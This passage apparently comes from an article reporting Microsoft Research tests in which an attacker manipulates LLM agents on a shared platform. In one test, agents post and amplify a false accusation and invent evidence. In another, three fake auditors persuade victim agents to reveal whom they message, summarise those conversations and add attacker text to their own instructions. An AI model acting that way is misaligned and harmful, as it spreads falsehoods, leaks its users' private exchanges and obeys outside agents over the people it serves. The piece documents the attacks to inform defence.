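In one test, the attacker persuaded an agent to post a false warning about another agent, then prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted in public, so a system that penalised false accusations would have punished the agent the attacker had used. Microsoft Research doesn't report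 whether the target's score fell or the target lost access to any tools.

In another test, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the same victim agents about a fictitious audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many of the victims complied. One revealed whom it had been messaging and summarised the conversations, and another added text from the attacker to its own instructions.

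The attacker controlled all three auditors, so checking with the other two gave the victims no independent evidence. Some agents refused, and one replied that agreement among several auditors is not a credential.

These demonstrations by researchers show that false accusations and fake witnesses can work on LLM agents with weeks of shared history, but Microsoft Research gives no success rates.

A few agents on the same platform began to warn others about suspicious messages, and one wrote a statement of privacy principles that became a top post. Other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Votes had helped to spread a useful warning, much as they had spread the false one.
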